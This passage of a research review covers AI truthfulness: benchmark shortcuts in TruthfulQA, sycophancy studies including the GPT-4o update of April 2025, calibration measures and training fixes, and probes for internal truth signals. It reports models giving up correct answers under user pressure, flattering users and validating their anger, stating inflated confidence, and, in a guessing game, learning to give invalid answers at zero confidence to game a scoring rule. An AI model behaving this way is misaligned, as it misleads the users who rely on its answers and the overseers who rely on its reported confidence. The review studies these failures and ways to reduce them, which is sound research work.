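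One plausible reason for the reversal is that the web also contains corrections. For example, TruthfulQA's source for its answer about cracking knuckles is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. A larger model may be better at learning whether a claim appears in reference works or in casual talk.

### Why TruthfulQA no longer measures the best models

Most later work used a multiple-choice version of the test, in which each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. The wrong answers often paraphrased each other, so a model could find the correct one by discarding the near-duplicates. In 2025 the test's creators replaced this version with one that offers a single wrong answer per question. They thought older scores were probably still valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also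 does better with two options.

The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the answer options from half of the questions, without the questions. It picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, based on only six features of the wording, such as the length of an answer and the number of negations. The paper's project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, and that the classifier scores higher than 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard.

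None of this proves that language models use the shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped their classifier, which left 476 of 790 and cut its accuracy to 52%. The ranking of 14 open models barely changed after the removal (a rank correlation of 0.915). Some imbalance is also natural, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no".

The test would have little left to measure even without shortcuts. Its creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested for the 2025 version, was already close to human level, and several generations of models have followed. In 2021 an outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers, so small differences between high scores mean little. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a developer could train on them by accident or on purpose.

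### How ratings come to reward agreement

Human feedback lets developers reward a true answer over a common one, but it also rewards whatever else raters like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when the researchers questioned its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also accepted false premises. They could name John Donne as the author of a poem, but often analysed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributed it to her.

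To find out whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used to train assistants. In each pair, a person had marked the better answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, empathetic or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the usual preference formula, but replaced the difference in reward scores with the sum α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃. Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much feature i matters to raters.

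The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability that an answer would be chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Even a small bias can matter, because reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward anything that reliably raises its score.

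The bias toward agreeing with users is worst where raters can't spot the error. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. Users who hold a misconception may be less willing to reward a correction than these raters, who had no stake in the answer.

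Sycophancy has causes other than human ratings. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of open models through training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so this result alone doesn't show that preference data is the cause, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that it is.

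### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that user ratings contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

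OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not give figures for the effect of each change.

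The review before release missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because a trial with a small number of users went well. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured what users liked.

### Giving up correct answers under pressure

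Later studies still find sycophancy, and its rate depends heavily on how the user disagrees. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text under several kinds of pressure. A plain false statement from the user produced a sycophantic answer 58% of the time on average, an appeal to authority 45%, and social pressure 40%. Results also varied widely between models, with a plain false statement causing the written reasoning to go wrong in 31% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Both are small models, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

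*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems. Performance fell by 7%, 11% or 34% relative to the normal score, depending on how the suggestion was presented. Models that did well without suggestions were only slightly more robust than others, and writing out the reasoning gave no clear protection.

A changed answer does harm only if the original was right, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* separates regressive sycophancy, a change from right to wrong, from progressive sycophancy, a change from wrong to right. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) counted both kinds of change as six models judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. Under false pressure, every model's accuracy fell, by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Changes from right to wrong were about three times as common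 as changes from wrong to right.

The pressure pushed models toward accepting what they had been told. Their accuracy on truthful statements held steady or rose slightly, while their accuracy on deceptive ones fell sharply, from 73% to 55% for OpenAI's o3. Random switching would have lowered both. The ratio of lost to gained correct answers is weaker evidence, because a model that is right 75% of the time and switches at random between two answers would also lose three correct answers for every one it gained.

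Comparing sycophancy rates between tests is risky. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not examined whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

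### When deferring to the user is reasonable

A user's disagreement can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises this possibility in its title, and Sharma and colleagues concede that how far a model should defer is a nuanced question. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 70%. A user who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, prefers the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is right is

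(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%,

so the model should switch. If the model had started at 95%, the user's answer would reach only 17%, and the model should keep its own.

A model that weighs evidence should give up firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative, most post-trained models dropped both equally often. *Talked Out of the Truth* reports that an appeal to authority swayed models less than a bare statement did. This is also hard to explain as evidence-weighing, because an appeal to authority should count for more.

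On the probability problems, some strong models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to wrong answers that came with a misleading justification written by a model. They may have deferred to the user or failed to find the flaw in the argument. Training a model to resist users would help only in the first case.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates deferring to the user from weighing the evidence by varying the evidence and the pressure independently. Each question comes with two texts that support opposite answers, and the user claims authority at one of three strengths or not at all. A model passes the test of pressure independence if its answer probabilities don't change with the user's claimed authority when the text stays the same. A model that ignores both the text and the user's claims would pass this test, so models must also respond to the evidence.

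This definition is too strict for some conversations because it gives no weight to a user's authority. A pharmacist's statement about a dose is some evidence, but a model that took it into account would fail by this definition.

A simpler check is whether the model already knew the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asks each question with and without pressure and sorts the results into four groups by whether the first answer was correct and whether the model kept it. A model that drops its first answer has failed to withstand pressure. If that answer was wrong, the model also lacks knowledge, perhaps only in the language of the question, and needs better training in that language as well.

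### Remedies for sycophancy

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that stating goals is not enough without strong tests. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, but gave no figures for the effect. GPT-5.4 Mini's result suggests that these steps did not remove sycophancy from OpenAI's smaller models.

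Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. They compared it with Claude 2's ordinary reward model and a simulated perfect judge that always preferred the truth. For each misconception, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers, and all three judges picked the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, and the perfect judge about 25%. The modified reward model did better than the ordinary one but much worse than the perfect judge. Some sets of answers may have contained no corrections, leaving even the perfect judge with only sycophantic answers to choose from.

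Rewarding a model for contradicting users could make it stubborn. *Pressure, What Pressure?* avoids this by rewarding the model separately for ignoring pressure and for following the evidence, and reports that enforcing both was enough to eliminate the failures found in its experiments. Those failures involved claims of authority, so flattery may need different treatment.

A single reward may also miss some kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Developers who check only the wording of answers could suppress one mode without noticing that another remains.

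## Confidence that does not match accuracy

Invented birthdays, popular myths and flattering replies would do less harm if each answer came with a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. Users could then check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest. Language models can estimate how likely their answers are to be right, but their estimates are often too high. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

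### Measuring the gap

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|,

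where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, all 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right answer in the example adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

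Another common measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence values would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows all three measures for the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
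|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% for right answers, 60% for wrong ones | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), uses the term "sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures sensitivity and ignores calibration. The Brier score reflects both, so a poor score can come from poor sensitivity or poor calibration, and the score also tends to improve when a model gets more answers right.

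Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 90% confidence and are always right, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 89% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 94.5%, so the bin shows no error. The choice of bins also changes the result. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) put the same number of answers in each bin. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

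### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a percentage it states, or from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. These estimates can differ widely for the same model and question.

Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter stands for the whole answer. In free text, a model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so the probability of any one phrasing understates how sure it is of the answer. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability tended to stay near 50%. It became more useful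 when the prompt contained 20 examples, or several other answers the model had sampled for the same question. However, many commercial services don't provide token probabilities.

Any chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is itself generated text and may depend on how the request is worded. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the stated confidence was almost unrelated to the signal of accuracy inside the models.

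To measure agreement, a researcher asks the same question several times with random sampling. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. This also works with any chatbot, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a person or program has to decide which answers match.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed the matching problem by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has four steps:

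1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

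If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in six of ten answers, Sydney in three and Melbourne in one, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers name Canberra in different words, the semantic entropy is zero, but an entropy based on exact wording would be ln 10, or about 2.30, the same as if the answers named ten different cities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping sometimes failed. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as conflicting and raised a false alarm.

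A more serious weakness is that entropy is also zero when all ten answers are the same wrong one, such as "Sydney". As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, entropy compares a model's possible answers with one another, not with the facts. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and warned that it would miss errors learned from common misconceptions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested one small Llama model and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. The paper proposes fine-tuning models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

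Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated errors separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores partly follow from this definition, which selects errors with no variation in meaning to detect.

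In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Checking whether a model's answers agree therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models grow. Checking against a different model can help, because models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap would presumably be greater between models that learned the same popular myth.

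### Base models were fairly well calibrated

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic measured the calibration of base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, using the probabilities the models assigned to lettered answer options. The largest models were fairly well calibrated across many subjects, including on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

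A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* described the GPT-4 base model as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training reduced its calibration significantly, which the report shows in two plots for a single test but does not explain. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) still found GPT-4 much better calibrated than its predecessor. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

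Pretraining doesn't explicitly train a model to judge its own answers, so good calibration needs an explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes one by applying the reasoning that explains why pretraining keeps δ small to the meaning of answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer, counting all phrasings, but is right only 60% of the time, pretraining should already have corrected the mismatch, provided that the correction is easy to learn. But the model can apply the correction only if it can predict which answer it is likely to give before it writes the first word.

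This condition predicts that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because it often cannot tell in advance which answer it will reach, and after post-training, which replaces the loss that kept its probabilities calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the results fit both predictions. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The theory includes a full proof that calibration is equivalent to having no such simple correction left, but its claim that pretraining finds every easy correction is a plausible assumption.

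### Why rewarding only correct answers produces overconfidence

Suppose a model has two candidate dates for an event, and the earlier one has a 60% chance of being right and the later one 40%. A calibrated base model gives the earlier date in 60% of its samples. If a developer then trains the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, mixing the dates in this way yields an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always giving the earlier date yields 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model toward always giving the earlier date. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples approach 100%, but it is still right only 60% of the time.

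Training doesn't correct a model that overstates its certainty, because the reward is the same whether the model claims 60% or 100% confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using a reward for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, this training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. The ECE and the Brier score of the model's stated confidence were both 0.37, which is what a model gets if it claims 100% confidence every time and is wrong on 37% of questions. The AUROC was 0.50, so the stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of the answer's tokens were nearly as inflated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

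On six other tests, the training raised the ECE of stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.46. But the base model's ECE on HotpotQA itself was even worse, at 0.53. Base models are well calibrated in their token probabilities and sampled answers, but not in the percentages they state.

Chat training may add to the problem. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

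### Rescaling confidence after training

If a model is consistently overconfident, a developer can correct its confidence without retraining it. Kadavath and colleagues did this for a model trained on human preferences by raising the temperature to 2.5. If the model gives two options probabilities of 97% and 3%, this change lowers the 97% to about 80% and leaves the model's choice the same. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three tests, although the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot repair.

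Temperature scaling can pull confidence in a two-way choice toward 50% but never past it. Platt scaling, a more flexible method, fits an S-shaped curve to answers that people have marked right or wrong. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied both methods to the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On a dataset of humorous headlines, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.329 to 0.031, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.136. The Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence. The corrected percentages matched the average accuracy but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

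Rescaling cannot add information that the original confidence scores lack. For the HotpotQA model that always claimed 100%, the best correction is to replace every 100% with 63%. That would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, but users still couldn't tell which answers to doubt. To fit the correction, developers also need graded answers to questions like those users will ask, because a curve fitted to trivia may not suit medical questions.

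### Rewarding a model for reporting its true chances

The other remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when a forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

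reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q). The expected reward rises while q is below p and falls once q is above it, so the best report is q = p. At the 70% accuracy in the opening example, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming 90% earns 0.45 and claiming 100% earns 0.40.

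If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. That depends on the reward for correctness. Under the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives no penalty, while an honest answer given with 70% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.21.

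The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19. A certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, which is higher. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

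On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward). On mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.23 the ordinary model would have scored by always stating 63% confidence. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the model no longer claiming certainty. A smaller part came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by the AUROC, which rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

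RLCR helped more on the six tests outside its training data, where simple rescaling is least reliable. On these tests, the average gap between the RLCR model's confidence and its accuracy (ECE) was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary model. A separate model trained to predict whether each answer was right came close, at 0.24, but developers would have to run two models. A gap of 21 points is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

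Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a percentage. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis helped little (ECE 0.34), so the reward mattered more than the prompt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar benefit from calibration training. After training, its model expressed low confidence in most of its remaining errors, and its rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold, with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

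### Calibration in 2026

Leading models have become much better at stating their confidence on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished, four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

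| Test-taker | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest random guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer ones did not always beat older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

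The human volunteer's confidence percentages added more information than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the best models, although this is a comparison with only one person. The Brier scores alone do not show this because they also depend on accuracy. Gemini answered 82.7% of questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.14 by stating 83% confidence every time. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored about 0.21 by stating 71% every time. The volunteer's actual score improved on this baseline by more than Gemini's did.

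On much harder tasks, a stronger, newer model was badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They excluded 13 that someone had already solved or that had no clear statement faithful to the original. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It settled nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

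The Brier score of these estimates was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the estimates were useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

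How the list was made probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems with high estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. The model also had to predict the outcome of days of work, which is harder than judging an answer it has already written. The two results are compatible, and they show why a good score on short questions is weak evidence that a model's confidence about long projects is accurate.

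### Calibrated and still wrong

Even perfect calibration would not make a model truthful. A model that gives every answer 10% confidence and is right one time in ten has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. GPT-5-mini came close to this on a dataset about how much control a text conveys. Platt scaling, which rescales confidence, reduced its ECE from 0.624 to 0.005, but the published scores suggest that only about 15% of its answers were right. Kalai and colleagues showed that calibration in base models is associated with errors on rarely stated facts.

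Calibration is still valuable because people and software can check or discard answers with low confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that when their largest models gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, it was right far more often than the models' answers in general. Sorting answers this way depends on confidence varying with the question, so developers should report AUROC or a similar measure alongside ECE. The model's output must also show users when its confidence is low.

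Good calibration on average can also hide a group of questions on which a model is badly overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. It gets 864 of 900 common facts right, but only 36 of 100 rare ones. Overall, 90% of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero, but a user who asks about rare facts gets a wrong answer 64% of the time. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a rescaling method for post-trained models, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers more even though those answers can still be wrong.

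## Internal signals of knowledge and truth

When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, its output shows no sign of doubt. The computation behind that answer may still differ from the computation behind a correct one. Researchers have looked for such differences in models whose internal values they can read, and have found several that predict hallucinations better than chance. Trying to repair a model by changing its internal values has been much less successful.

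### Reading a model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for that token by adding its results to them. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, the list is 4,096 numbers long. Researchers call these numbers, and the intermediate values inside each layer, activations. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and individual units called neurons respond to patterns in the list.

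The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits one weight to each number. For a new example, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w · h is the sum of their products. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and p approaches 1 as an example moves further along it. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether the output changes, a technique called steering.

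A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can find only what the researcher has labeled. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Its training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the number of directions in use. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it.

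### Familiar names and the default to decline

In March 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a study that used such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, decides whether to answer. The researchers asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, a question about a name it had no information on. Haiku answered pickleball when it continued text as a base model does, but as an assistant it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

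The study traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The user-assistant conversation format activates them, so they seem to be on by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model then replies "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

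The same mechanism can cause a hallucination when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

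This plausibly explains some hallucinations, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one model. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models, using many more names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they measured the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names that activated it. The features that best separated the two groups across all four types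 of name were in the middle layers. One activated for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, while removing that feature's direction from its weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent details about a made-up athlete it had declined to discuss. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

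The features came from the base model, but they controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training may therefore partly reuse a signal from pretraining to teach a model to refuse. The "unknown" feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which interfered with recalling facts about the named entity.

Permanently turning up the "unknown" feature would be a poor remedy, because doing so also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. A developer needs a signal that depends on the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in an older Gemma chat model. The feature is active in text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and its activation just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, where 0.5 is chance.

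### Is there a direction for truth?

A probe might also detect whether a statement is true, even if the model didn't write it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, compared with about 56% for labeling every answer false. Probes on many other heads did no better than chance.

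Li and colleagues also found that the probe was right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers were. They took this as a sign that the model contains correct information it does not express. But the comparison is uneven, since the probe only judges an existing answer, while the model has to write one.

The main objection to truth probes is that they may detect something else that usually goes with truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, while Levinstein and Herrmann found that another group's probes failed when a statement contained "not".

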